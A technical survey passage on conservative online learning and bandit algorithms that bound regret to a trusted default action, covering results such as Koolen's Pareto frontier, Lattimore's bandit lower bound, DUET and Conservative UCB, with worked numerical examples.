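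The regret to the best action is at most the ordinary learner's regret plus $2\sqrt{C\ln C}$, where $C$ is an upper limit on how far the default's total reward falls short of a perfect score of 1 in every round. In the worst case $C = T$, which adds about 13,400 over three million rounds. If the default falls short by only 10,000 over the whole run, the added term is about 600. Sani and colleagues also give a version that does not need to know $C$ in advance.

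### The exact price

To keep its loss to the default constant, a learner must allow regret somewhat above $\sqrt{T}$ to the best action. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ to the best action loses order $\sqrt{T}$ to the average on some sequence, even with two actions. Their adversary makes the trailing action win next if the learner sharply increases its weight on the leading action, and lets the leader win again if the increase is slow.

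The constants in this proof are too small to matter in practice. If a learner's regret to the best action is at most $\sqrt{T}$, the proof shows only that its loss to the average is at least about $4 \times 10^{-16}\sqrt{T}$. By the second part of the theorem, regret of at most $\sqrt{T\log T}/10$ still forces a loss of order $T^{0.02}$, but $T^{0.02}$ is only about 1.3 for three million rounds. Even-Dar and colleagues left open whether every algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ must have a loss that grows as a power of $T$.

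In *Prediction strategies without loss*, Kapralov and Panigrahy (2010) give an algorithm that, for any small $Z$, has regret of order $\sqrt{T\log(K/Z)}$ to the best action and loses at most order $Z\sqrt{T}$ to the default. Setting $Z = 1/\sqrt{T}$ keeps the loss to the default constant, and a smaller choice such as $Z = 1/T$ makes it shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

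Their algorithm compares two strategies by a running difference that gives older rounds less weight, and it bets more on whichever strategy is ahead. This weighting is essential because an algorithm that counts all past rounds equally runs into the trade-off for difference-based algorithms. However, the explicit constant in their two-action theorem is large. If the default is the average of the two actions and may lose 1 over three million rounds, the theorem bounds the regret to the best action by about 33,000. D-Prod's bound is lower in this case, although it grows faster with $T$.

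Another way to match the default is to give actions unequal starting weights, provided the algorithm can use them properly. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) studies learning from infinitely many strategies, which cannot all start with the same weight. Its method adds random noise to each action's total so far, so that an adversary cannot predict its choice, and then picks the action with the best noisy total.

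Hutter and Poland give each action a starting weight $e^{-k}$ and prove a regret bound of the form $\sqrt{kL}$ against that action, where $L$ is the best action's total shortfall from a perfect score. They had to arrange the actions in a hierarchy to get this bound, because the simpler version gives only $k\sqrt{L}$. A default with half the starting weight has $k = \ln 2$, so its bound is still of order $\sqrt{T}$. To lose much less to the default, the learner must give it almost all of the starting weight.

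*The Pareto Regret Frontier* (Koolen, 2013) works out exactly which pairs of regret guarantees are possible with two actions. In one round, the learner can guarantee regret of at most 0 against one action and 1 against the other, or any mixture of the two. In two rounds, it can guarantee 1/2 against both. In three, it can guarantee 1/4 against the default and 5/4 against the other action. Plotted with one regret on each axis, the best possible pairs form a line with corners. After each additional round, the new corners are the midpoints between neighbouring old corners, plus the extreme points $(0, T)$ and $(T, 0)$, where $T$ is the new number of rounds.

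Divided by $\sqrt{T}$, these lines approach a smooth curve, for which Koolen gives a formula. At three million rounds it yields the following guarantees:

| Regret to the default | Smallest possible regret to the other action |
|---|---|
| 691 | 691 |
| 174 | 1,732 |
| 10 | about 3,700 |
| 1 | about 5,000 |
| 0 | 3,000,000 |

Reducing the most the learner can lose to the default from 691 to 1 adds about 4,300 to its regret against the other action, or 0.0014 per round. Reducing that limit to 0 would prevent the learner from ever trying the other action, because the first attempt might do worse than the default.

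The second row also replaces the tiny constant in Even-Dar and colleagues' proof with a realistic one, although here the default is one of the two actions rather than their average. A learner with regret of $\sqrt{T}$ to the other action must risk losing about $0.1\sqrt{T}$ to the default.

Koolen then checks a formula based on starting weights. If the other action has a starting weight of $q$ and the default $1-q$, the formula gives a regret of $\sqrt{T\ln(1/q)}$ to the other action and $\sqrt{T\ln(1/(1-q))}$ to the default. For large $T$, this pair is achievable but not optimal. With $q = 1/T$ and three million rounds, the formula gives a regret of about 6,700 to the other action and 1 to the default. On the exact curve, the same regret to the default goes with a regret of 5,000 to the other action.

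The constant limit on loss in Koolen's results applies after every round, not only at the end, because the guarantee covers every possible sequence. If the learner were further behind an action than the guarantee allows in the middle of the run, an adversary could make all actions earn the same from then on, and the learner would still be too far behind at the end.

Koolen's paper leaves open the optimal trade-off for more than two actions, but two-action learners can be combined to handle $K$ actions. Pairing the actions off as in a knockout tournament gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}\,\ln K$. A better method is to set one action against a combination of all the others, then split that combination in the same way, and so on. Each learner has a fairly large regret to the single action, which allows its regret to the combination to be tiny. This gives regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, the same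 rate as exponential weights.

Koolen's optimal strategy requires knowing $T$ in advance. Andoni and Panigrahy (2013), in *A Differential Equations Approach to Optimizing Regret Trade-offs*, find the exact two-action trade-off when the length of the run is unknown. They weight recent rewards more heavily than old ones, so their result limits the loss over a moving window instead of the whole run. Lattimore shows that protecting the default increases regret against the other actions far more under bandit feedback.

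### Adjusting to easier rewards

All these guarantees are designed for the worst case, so the algorithms lose more than necessary when rewards are stochastic and one action is clearly better. Suppose the best action beats the default by exactly 0.1 in every round. Phased Aggression with $R = 1{,}024$ doubles its weight on the ordinary learner only after the default falls 2,048 behind, which takes about 20,500 rounds, and it does this ten times. By the time it fully follows the ordinary learner, it has lost about 18,400 relative to the best action. If we had known that the ordinary learner's regret would stay below 32, we could have set $R = 32$ and lost about 260.

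Sani and colleagues' algorithm solves part of this problem. Its default can be to always follow the current leader, which does very well on stochastic rewards. But then the algorithm guarantees performance close to that strategy's, not to that of the company's trusted action. Nesting this algorithm inside a second copy that has the trusted action as its default doesn't help much, because the outer copy adds $2\sqrt{C\ln C}$ to the regret bound again.

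COMPASS-Hedge, the algorithm that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates $R$ as it goes. It runs exponential weights as the ordinary learner and mixes it with the default, as Phased Aggression does. It starts with an estimate of $R = 2$ and makes two checks after each round:

- If the ordinary learner's observed regret since the last restart is above the estimate, a new stage begins. The algorithm doubles the estimate, several times if necessary, and goes back to playing mostly the default.
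- Otherwise, if the default has fallen more than twice the estimate behind the best action, a new phase begins within the same stage. The algorithm restarts the ordinary learner and doubles its share.

With full feedback, the algorithm can make both checks no matter which action it played. When rewards are easy, the ordinary learner's regret stays small, so the estimate does too, and the algorithm soon leaves an inferior default. On hard sequences, the estimate grows towards $\sqrt{T}$.

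Hu and colleagues prove three bounds for this one algorithm, which needs to know neither $T$ nor the type of rewards:

| Comparison | Rewards | Regret at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Default | any | $\log^2 T$ |
| Best action | adversarial | $\sqrt{T\log K}\,\log^2 T$ |
| Best action | stochastic, with a gap of $\Delta$ between the best two actions | $\log K\,\log^2 T/\Delta$ |

The loss to the default is no longer constant because the gains from earlier phases don't quite offset the possible loss in the next one. Each completed phase may gain up to 2 less than it would under Phased Aggression. A run has at most about $\log T$ stages, each with at most about $\log T$ phases, so these shortfalls add up to at most order $\log^2 T$.

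These logarithms are large enough to matter. For three million rounds, $\log^2 T$ is about 220, so the possible loss to the default is about 220, ignoring constants, compared with 1 for Phased Aggression. The adversarial bound for two actions is about 320,000, or 0.11 per round, which is a weak guarantee at this length. The stochastic bound is only useful when the gap is fairly large. Again ignoring constants, it is about 1,500 for a gap of 0.1 and about 150,000 for a gap of 0.001.

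The two bounds on regret to the best action also need assumptions. The adversarial bound assumes that the learner's history can change an action's expected reward by at most some amount in each round, and that these amounts add up to at most a constant times $\sqrt{n}$ over any stretch of $n$ rounds. Rewards that an adversary fixed before the run meet this condition, but an opponent at rock-paper-scissors who changes strategy completely in response to the learner's past moves violates it. Hu and colleagues show that the bound weakens gradually if the sums grow faster. If they grow like $n^{3/4}$, for example, the regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

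The stochastic bound requires a single best action. Suppose two actions are equally good and both beat the default. Over $T$ rounds, one will earn about $\sqrt{T}$ more than the other by chance. The ordinary learner's observed regret to the luckier action can then be of order $\sqrt{T}$, even if the learner never made a bad choice. COMPASS-Hedge treats this as a sign of hard rewards, so it raises its estimate and is slow to leave the default. Hu and colleagues describe removing the single-best-action assumption as a major open question.

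Hu and colleagues also don't know whether the extra logarithms are necessary. If the goal is only to protect the default and handle adversarial rewards, a learner that knows the right size of $R$ can keep its loss constant. The logarithms arise because the learner has to find $R$ during the run. Hu and colleagues suggest that an update like D-Prod's might avoid them, since it protects the default without estimating $R$, but nobody has yet proved that such an update also achieves the faster rate on stochastic rewards.

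## When only the chosen outcome is visible, matching the default is expensive

With full feedback, a learner can lose only a constant amount to a single default action while keeping its regret to the best action near $\sqrt{T}$, but no learner can do this under bandit feedback. Lattimore proved that if a learner's worst-case regret to one action is $B$, its worst-case regret to some other action is at least of order $TK/B$. If $B$ is a constant, the worst-case regret to every other action grows in proportion to $T$.

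With two actions, the precise form of the theorem gives $T/B$. Ignoring constants, the trade-off over a million rounds is:

| Limit on regret to the default | Regret to the other action | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

An ordinary bandit learner roughly achieves the top row, since it treats both actions alike and has regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ against each.

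### Why small improvements cost so much to find

Suppose the default page earns exactly 0.5 per visitor. A new page earns 1 or 0 at random, and its average is either $0.5+\varepsilon$ or $0.5-\varepsilon$. The observed average of $n$ trials is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials to tell whether the new page is better or worse. If it is worse, each trial earns $\varepsilon$ less than the default on average, and the whole test loses about $1/\varepsilon$.

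A learner that may lose only $B$ cannot finish this test when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than about $1/B$. It has to give up on the new page early, even in the good world, because the results look much the same in both worlds. In the good world, giving up loses $\varepsilon$ per round, which adds up to about $T/B$ over the run when $\varepsilon$ is close to $1/B$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $B = 10$, the learner can run about 1,000 trials. The better page would get about 510 clicks in those trials and the worse one about 490, but chance alone typically moves either count by 16.

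Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, turn this argument into a short proof with explicit constants. They set $\varepsilon = 1/(22B)$. In the bad world, the limit on losses then allows at most $22B^2$ trials on average. Each trial provides at most $22\varepsilon^2$ units of evidence, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the learner collects at most

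$$22B^2 \times 22\varepsilon^2 = 1$$

unit in total. With so little evidence, no rule can be reliable in both worlds. If $B$ is below $\sqrt{T}/30$, the learner has less than a 5% chance of playing the new page in more than half the rounds of the bad world. It follows that in the good world it has at least a 13% chance of playing the page in no more than half the rounds, which costs at least $\varepsilon T/2$. The regret to the better page is therefore at least $T/(330B)$, or about 300 for a million rounds and $B = 10$.

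This is far below the 100,000 in the table, and a simple rule shows that the table does overstate the cost in this example. The learner shows every visitor the new page until the page has fallen $B$ clicks behind the default's 0.5 per visitor, and then drops it for good. It can never lose more than $B$. By the standard formula for a gambler going broke, it drops a page that is better by $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-8\varepsilon B}$, so its expected regret to that page is at most

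$$\varepsilon T e^{-8\varepsilon B} \le \frac{T}{22B}.$$

With $B = 10$ and a million rounds, this is about 4,600. The worst case is a page that is better by 0.0125, which the learner drops with probability 37%. It drops a page that is better by 0.1 in only about 3 runs out of 10,000. With a small $B$, the learner therefore mainly misses small improvements.

A longer run doesn't help, because the limit applies to the total loss and allows no more trials than before. Lengthening the run to a hundred million rounds raises the quitting rule's worst case from 4,600 to 460,000. With full feedback and the same limit of 10, Koolen's exact curve rises only from about 1,950 to about 27,000.

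With more than two actions, the learner has to test each alternative separately, and the costs add up. If $B_a$ is the worst-case regret to action $a$, an advantage much smaller than $B_a/T$ is not worth finding. Testing for an advantage of that size costs about $T/B_a$ when the action is in fact worse. Ignoring constants, Lattimore's full condition is that the regret to the default must cover all these tests:

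$$B_0 \ge \sum_{a \ne 0} \frac{T}{B_a}.$$

With ten pages and a million visitors, treating the pages equally gives a regret of about 3,000 against each one. Reducing the regret against the default to 1,000 raises it to about 9,000 against each of the other nine. Favouring some alternatives over others gains a company little. Lattimore shows that the regret against the default and the order of preference among the other pages determine the remaining regrets, up to a factor of $\log K$.

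The argument depends on noise. If each page earned the same amount every time, trying each one once would reveal the best and lose at most 1 per page.

### Algorithms that reach the limit

The quitting rule needs one alternative and a default whose reward is known and constant. Unbalanced MOSS, Lattimore's algorithm for stochastic rewards, needs neither. It takes as input $T$ and a target regret $B_a$ for each action, and in every round plays the action with the highest value of

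$$m(a) + \sqrt{\frac{4}{n_a}\,\log_+\!\frac{(T/B_a)^2}{n_a}} - \frac{B_a}{T}.$$

Here $m(a)$ is the action's average reward so far, $n_a$ is how many times the learner has played it, and $\log_+$ is the logarithm with negative values replaced by 0. The middle term is a bonus for actions played few times, as in UCB. The last term is a penalty equal to the regret per round that the target allows.

Suppose the targets are 100 for the default and 10,000 for a new page, over a million rounds. The page's bonus disappears after 10,000 trials. From then on, the learner plays the page only if its observed average is at least about 0.01 above the default's. If the page's true advantage is smaller than that, a learner that misses it loses at most 10,000 relative to the page, which matches the page's target. If the page is worse by 0.01, the learner loses 100 relative to the default over the 10,000 trials,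 which matches the default's target.

Lattimore proves that the regret to every action is at most 252 times its target if the targets satisfy the condition above. This settles how the trade-off scales, but in this example the upper bound on regret is 25,200 for the default and too large to be useful for the new page. Lattimore writes that careful tuning would lower the constant without much practical benefit. In a small simulation with two actions and 5,000 rounds, Unbalanced MOSS did better than ordinary MOSS when the favoured action was best and significantly worse when it was not. With ten actions, it did better when one of the two most favoured actions was best and worse when any of the other eight was.

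These bounds are for the worst case, in which the best action has only a small advantage. Lattimore also gives a UCB-based version with bounds larger by a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$. When the gaps between actions are fixed and the run is long enough, its regret grows like $\log T$, the same rate as ordinary UCB. This requires the best action's target to grow more slowly than $T/\sqrt{\log T}$, which rules out a constant target for the default.

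For adversarial rewards, the known algorithm has a regret bound that exceeds the limit by a logarithmic factor. Lattimore uses Exp3, the bandit version of exponential weights, and gives the default most of the starting weight. The regret is at most $B$ to the default and of order $(TK/B)\log(TK/B^2)$ to the other actions. With two actions and a million rounds, the explicit bound on regret to the other action is about 9,100 for $B = 1{,}000$ and 267,000 for $B = 100$. For $B = 10$ it exceeds a million, so it guarantees nothing. Lattimore left open whether a better algorithm could remove the logarithmic factor.

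### A default that already tries everything

All these lower bounds assume that playing the default reveals nothing about the other actions. Müller and colleagues keep bandit feedback but assume a randomized default that plays every action with probability at least $\delta$. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy plays each move with probability 1/3. The learner's regret to the default is then measured against the default's average reward over its random choices.

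A learner that follows such a default sees results from every action, and it loses nothing relative to the default by trying them, because the default would have tried them too. Under this assumption, Müller and colleagues achieve an expected loss of at most 1 relative to the default and regret of order $\sqrt{T}/\delta$ relative to the best action, up to logarithmic factors, even with adversarial rewards.

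The algorithm adapts Phased Aggression, which follows an ordinary learner more often as the default falls behind. With full feedback, the algorithm can add up what every action would have earned. Under bandit feedback, it has to estimate these totals, which it does using importance weighting.

Importance weighting scales up each observation to make up for the times when the learner did not see that action. It is easiest to describe with shortfalls from a perfect reward of 1. If the learner plays action $a$ with probability $p_t(a)$, the estimated shortfall is

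$$\hat{\ell}_t(a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1 - x_t(a)}{p_t(a)} & \text{if the learner played } a, \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the learner plays B with probability 0.1, and B's reward this round is 0.7, so the true shortfall is 0.3. The estimate is 0.3/0.1 = 3 if the learner plays B and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.3. The average equals the true shortfall for any sequence of rewards, as long as the adversary cannot see the learner's random draw before setting them.

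The estimates are right on average but can be very noisy. If the learner played B with probability 0.001, the estimate would be 300 each time it did. A single observation like that could make the default look far behind and trigger a new phase. The analysis of Phased Aggression also requires a limit on how much the ordinary learner can lose in a phase, measured on the estimates, that holds in every run.

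The randomising default provides such a limit because, in every phase except the last, the algorithm follows the default at least half the time and so plays each action with probability at least $\delta/2$. No estimate can then exceed $2/\delta$. Exponential weights has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ when shortfalls lie between 0 and 1, and a range of $2/\delta$ raises this to order $\sqrt{T}/\delta$. Müller and colleagues use this larger figure as the regret bound $R$ in Phased Aggression. The rest of the argument also holds for the estimated totals, and because the estimates are right on average, the expected loss to the default is at most 1.

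In the last phase, the algorithm stops playing the default and runs ordinary Exp3. It may play some actions very rarely, so the estimates have no fixed limit. By then, the earlier phases have built up an estimated lead of at least $R - 1$ over the default. Exp3's expected regret is at most $R$, so the lead covers all but at most 1 of it.

### How much randomness the default needs

Müller and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some defaults that play every action with probability at least $\delta$, any learner with a constant limit on its loss to the default has regret of at least order $\sqrt{T/\delta}$ to the best action. The proof again uses one action that always earns 0.5 and another that is slightly better or slightly worse. The default plays the uncertain action with probability $\delta$, which gives the learner about $\delta T$ free trials. These trials cannot reveal a difference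 much smaller than $1/\sqrt{\delta T}$, and missing an advantage of that size in every round costs

$$T \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta T}} = \sqrt{\frac{T}{\delta}}.$$

The learner could make more trials than the default does, but each one increases the loss by about $1/\sqrt{\delta T}$ if the action is worse. A constant limit on the loss therefore allows only about $\sqrt{\delta T}$ extra trials, which adds little to the $\delta T$ that the default already provides.

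Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are:

| Smallest probability in the default, $\delta$ | Guaranteed by the algorithm, $\sqrt{T}/\delta$ | Unavoidable, $\sqrt{T/\delta}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 |

In the bottom row, the algorithm's guarantee is useless, since no learner can lose more than a million. The factors omitted from the table also matter in the other rows. The full bound, as in the original Phased Aggression, is about $2R\log_2 R$, which for $\delta = 0.1$ is at least 25 times the figure in the table.

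The lower bound also shows how this result fits with Lattimore's. As $\delta$ falls towards $1/T$, following the default provides only about one trial of an action in the whole run, and $\sqrt{T/\delta}$ rises to $T$. A default that is a single action has $\delta = 0$, so the algorithm's guarantee does not apply and Lattimore's theorem applies instead. Full feedback removes the need for trials, so Hu and colleagues' COMPASS-Hedge can protect a default that never plays some of the actions.

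For stochastic rewards, Müller and colleagues give a different algorithm whose main regret term matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. It starts with the default's probabilities and keeps confidence bounds on each action's average reward. It changes the probabilities only when it finds a change that would be an improvement for every set of averages within the bounds. As long as the bounds hold, the expected reward therefore never falls from one round to the next, so it is at least as high as the default's in every round. However, the regret bound also has a term of order $\log T/\delta^2$, which is larger than the main term until $T$ is well above $1/\delta^3$, or well over a million rounds for $\delta = 0.01$.

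For adversarial rewards, DUET, an algorithm from *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, has regret of order $\sqrt{T/\delta}\,\log^3 T$. This removes the gap in $\delta$, up to logarithmic factors. In return, the loss to the default may grow like $\log T$ instead of staying constant.

The improvement comes from bounding the average squared estimate rather than the largest one. Müller and colleagues allow for the largest possible estimate, $2/\delta$, whose square is $4/\delta^2$. Estimates that large are rare, because they occur only when the learner plays an action it had a small probability of choosing. The average squared estimate in the regret bound is at most $2/\delta$, and replacing $4/\delta^2$ with $2/\delta$ turns $\sqrt{T}/\delta$ into $\sqrt{T/\delta}$.

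An average does not limit a particular run, so DUET cannot fix $R$ in advance. Like COMPASS-Hedge, it starts with a small value and doubles it when necessary. Each value of $R$ can add at most 2 to the loss, and the number of values it uses grows like $\log T$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a million rounds, the bound on the expected loss to the default is 56, compared with 1 for Müller and colleagues' algorithm.

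DUET does not require $T$ as an input. If the rewards are stochastic and a single best action leads by a gap of $\Delta$, DUET's regret to that action is only of order $\log^4 T/(\delta\Delta)$. But the logarithms make the adversarial bound very large. With two actions and $\delta = 0.1$, it drops below $T$ only after about 140 billion rounds, even if the unspecified constant is 1. For adversarial rewards, it remains unclear whether a learner can have both a constant loss to the default and regret of order $\sqrt{T/\delta}$.

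### Systems that already randomise

Some companies already have a default of this kind. Suppose Zonlex has long sent 90% of its visitors to the current page and split the other 10% equally among nine alternatives. If it treats this arrangement as the default, then $\delta$ is 1/90, and a million visitors give each alternative about 11,000 views without losing any clicks relative to the default. The company could replace the fixed split with Müller and colleagues' algorithm and expect to get at most one click fewer than the split would have produced.

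The company has to know the probabilities, because importance weighting divides by them. The choice must also be random. If the old system showed one page only to people on mobile phones, the company could not tell from that traffic how the page would do with everyone else.

When an action combines several parts, the default doesn't need to play every combination. Hu and colleagues designed DUET for problems such as choosing a route through a network, where the learner sees the delay on each link it uses and the total delay is the sum. The default only has to use each link with probability at least $\delta$. It doesn't ever have to take the best route, as long as the routes it does take cover all of that route's links. This assumption is much easier to meet than one that requires the default to play every route, since a network with a few dozen links can have millions of routes.

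If the default never plays some actions, the learner can leave them out. The loss to the default stays constant, but the learner then competes only with the best action that the default plays. Müller and colleagues do this in their poker experiments.

The guarantee is also only as safe as the default. In the Zonlex example, if the nine alternatives earn nothing and the current page earns 0.5, the 90/10 split earns 450,000 over a million visitors, while the current page alone would earn 500,000. A learner that matches the split to within one click may therefore finish 50,001 behind the page the manager trusts. The assumption is worse when an action can injure someone, because it requires a default that already takes that action at random, and a hospital's standard treatment does not include giving an untested drug to one patient in a hundred.

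Adding randomness to a single trusted action doesn't get around Lattimore's theorem either. With two actions, playing the alternative with probability $\delta$ can lose up to $\delta T$ relative to the trusted action. To keep that loss below 100 over a million rounds, $\delta$ can be at most 1/10,000, which gives only about 100 trials of the alternative. The unavoidable regret $\sqrt{T/\delta}$ is then about 100,000, ten times the 10,000 on Lattimore's frontier. Unbalanced MOSS does better because it soon stops trying an alternative that is clearly bad, and can try one that is close to the default more often. A larger $\delta$ would give more information, but the company would be accepting a loss relative to the trusted action that grows in proportion to the length of the run.

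## Allowing a fixed percentage loss against the default

Under bandit feedback, a constant limit on losses hinders learning because a long run allows no more trials of other actions than a short one. A percentage guarantee allows more trials as the run goes on. If the default earns 0.5 per round and α = 0.1, the learner may be 5 behind the default after 100 rounds and 50,000 behind after a million. Wu and colleagues call learning under this rule a conservative bandit problem. For stochastic rewards, they prove that the rule adds regret that grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

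### The safety budget

In average rewards, the safety budget after $t$ rounds is

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

and the guarantee holds as long as $Z_t$ never falls below zero. Playing action $a$ once changes the budget by $\mu(a) - (1-\alpha)\mu_0$. With $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each default round adds 0.05 and a worthless action costs 0.45, so nine default rounds pay for one trial. An action doesn't have to beat the default to add to the budget. One that earns 0.48 on average adds 0.03 per round, and one that earns 0.9 adds 0.45, as much as nine default rounds.

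The learner needs $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ default rounds to offset each trial that earns nothing, whatever the default earns. Under a 1% rule, it needs 99.

The learner doesn't know the averages, so it cannot calculate its budget exactly. It has to decide how much budget to save before experimenting, and how much credit to give an action that has done well in a few trials.

### BudgetFirst: save, then learn

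The simplest method, BudgetFirst, plays only the default until its budget covers the largest regret an ordinary learner is likely to have over the whole run. It then switches to UCB and stops checking the budget.

If UCB's regret is at most $R$ with high probability, this warm-up takes about $R/(\alpha\mu_0)$ rounds. For ten pages and a million visitors, $R$ is about 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the first 63,000 visitors see only the default. The learner finds out nothing about the other pages in that time. If one of them is much better, the regret from the warm-up is proportional to its length, and the worst-case regret is of order

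$$\frac{\sqrt{KT}}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

up to logarithms. The safety rule therefore multiplies the regret by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 here. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, later showed that a learner that knows how far the default is below the best action can use a warm-up that hardly depends on $T$.

### Conservative UCB: spend the budget as it comes in

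Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, Conservative UCB, starts experimenting as soon as it can afford one trial. It initially assumes that the learner knows $\mu_0$, which is reasonable for a default with a long record. In each round it does the following:

1. For each alternative $a$, take the average reward $m(a)$ from the $n_a$ trials so far and compute a margin of error. The simplest version is
$$w(a) = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\bigl((K-1)\,n_a^3/\delta\bigr)}{n_a}}.$$
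2. Set the upper confidence bound to $m(a) + w(a)$ and the lower bound $\lambda_t(a)$ to $m(a) - w(a)$, or to 0 if that is negative. For the default, both bounds are $\mu_0$. An untried action has a lower bound of 0 and no upper limit.
3. Pick the action with the highest upper bound as the candidate, $c_t$, just as UCB would.
4. Compute a lower bound on what the budget would be after playing the candidate:
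$$\xi_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \lambda_t(a_s) + \lambda_t(c_t) - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t.$$
5. If $\xi_t \ge 0$, play the candidate. Otherwise, play the default.

The sum in step 4 applies the latest lower bounds to all earlier rounds, so when new evidence shows that an action is good, the learner also gets credit for having played it before. As long as the confidence bounds hold, the true budget is at least $\xi_t$ whenever the learner plays a candidate, and playing the default only adds to it. The percentage rule therefore holds in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$.

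We follow the algorithm through the earlier example, in which the default earns 0.5 and the one untried action earns either 0.9 or nothing. Let $\delta = 0.01$, and suppose for simplicity that the action returns exactly its average reward every time, although the learner still allows for noise.

In the good world, the first trial comes in round 10. The margin of error after one trial is about 3, so a single reward of 0.9 leaves the lower bound at 0. The learner continues at one trial in ten until about round 390, when the lower bound rises above 0. By then the true budget is about 35, but the lower bound guarantees a budget of only about 0.2.

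After that the estimate improves quickly. From about round 425, playing the action no longer uses up the allowed loss, and the learner never returns to the default. By then it has played the default 367 times and lost about 147 relative to the better action. This loss stays the same even if the run lasts a million rounds. Over that run, a learner required to keep every action safe would lose at least 396,000, and BudgetFirst would lose about 11,000 in its warm-up, ignoring constants and logarithms.

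In the bad world, the learner tries the worthless action 159 times, once every ten rounds, before that action's upper bound falls below 0.5. By round 1,590 the learner has earned 715.5, exactly 90% of the 795 that the default would have earned, so it has used up the entire allowed loss. It needs this many trials because the algorithm sets the bound's margin wide enough for noise with a standard deviation of about 1. A margin designed for rewards between 0 and 1 would be half as wide, and 30 trials would be enough.

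Wu and colleagues also consider a variant where, when the candidate is too risky, the learner plays the action with the highest lower bound instead of always playing the default. This is at least as safe and never increases the regret of that round, as long as the confidence bounds hold. They argue that it reduces the total regret by at most a constant factor.

### When the default's average is unknown

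If the learner doesn't know $\mu_0$, it has to estimate it like any other average. The default's average enters the budget twice, because it determines both what the learner has earned in default rounds and the minimum it has to reach. If $n_0$ is the number of default rounds so far, these two parts combine to

$$\bigl(n_0 - (1-\alpha)\,t\bigr)\,\mu_0.$$

Suppose the learner has played the default 80 times and is choosing an action for round 100, with $\alpha = 0.1$. The expression is then $(80 - 90)\mu_0 = -10\mu_0$. This is lowest when $\mu_0$ is high, so the learner uses the default's upper confidence bound. If that bound is 0.1 too high, the learner underestimates its budget by 1. If it had used a lower bound on $\mu_0$ for its earnings and an upper bound for the requirement, each off by 0.1, it would have underestimated the budget by 17.

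When $n_0$ is at least $(1-\alpha)t$, the default rounds alone satisfy the rule for any value of $\mu_0$, so the first trial can still come in round 10. Wu and colleagues prove that not knowing $\mu_0$ increases the regret bound by only a constant factor.

The same double counting can occur between the default and a candidate when their estimates rely on the same data. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this by bounding the difference between the two rewards directly. With this bound, the learner in Cheng's experiments had to fall back on the default much less often.

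### The price of the guarantee

With probability at least $1-\delta$, Conservative UCB satisfies the percentage rule throughout and has regret of order

$$\sqrt{KTL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows like $\log(KT/\delta)$. The first term is what ordinary UCB pays without a safety rule. The second is the price of safety, and it is added to the regret instead of multiplying it. For ten pages and a million visitors, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two methods compare as follows:

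| Default's average reward | Permitted loss | BudgetFirst | Conservative UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 63,000 | 3,400 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 632,000 | 5,200 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 632,000 | 5,200 |

The omitted factors are large. In the two-action example, the theorem's bound on the safety cost over a million rounds is more than 10,000, while the actual cost was about 147.

A more detailed version of the bound shows when safety is cheap. Let $\Delta_a$ be the gap between the best action's average and that of action $a$, with $\Delta_0$ for the default. The main part of the safety cost is then proportional to

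$$\frac{L}{\alpha\mu_0} \sum_{a \ne 0} \frac{\Delta_0}{\max\{\Delta_a,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta_a\}}.$$

Each alternative adds at most 2 to the sum. Suppose the default is 0.01 below the best page and eight other pages are 0.3 below the best page. The best page contributes 1 and each poor page contributes 1/30, so the sum is about 1.3 instead of the maximum of 18. The learner discards the poor pages quickly and loses little while using the default, which is nearly as good as the best page.

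The guarantee can also hold for the expected total instead of with high probability. The learner then sets $\delta = 1/T$ and uses a slightly smaller $\alpha$ to offset the rare runs in which the confidence bounds fail. The regret is of the same order.

### Why the learner stops needing the default

The proof looks at the last round in which the learner plays the default. Assume that the confidence bounds hold and that some alternative is better than the default. That alternative's upper bound is then always above $\mu_0$, so the default is never the candidate, and the learner plays it only when $\xi_t$ is negative. Rearranging this condition shows that the income from all earlier default rounds was too small to cover the apparent cost of the alternatives:

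$$\alpha\mu_0\, n_0 \;<\; 1 + \sum_{a \ne 0} n_a\bigl((1-\alpha)\mu_0 - \lambda_t(a)\bigr).$$

An action's lower bound is at most $2\sqrt{L/n_a}$ below its true average, so its term in the sum is at most

$$n_a\bigl((1-\alpha)\mu_0 - \mu(a)\bigr) + 2\sqrt{L\,n_a}.$$

If the action's average is below the safety threshold of $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$, both parts grow with the number of trials. But UCB stops choosing an action after about $4L/\Delta_a^2$ trials, so the total is at most of order $L/\Delta_a$.

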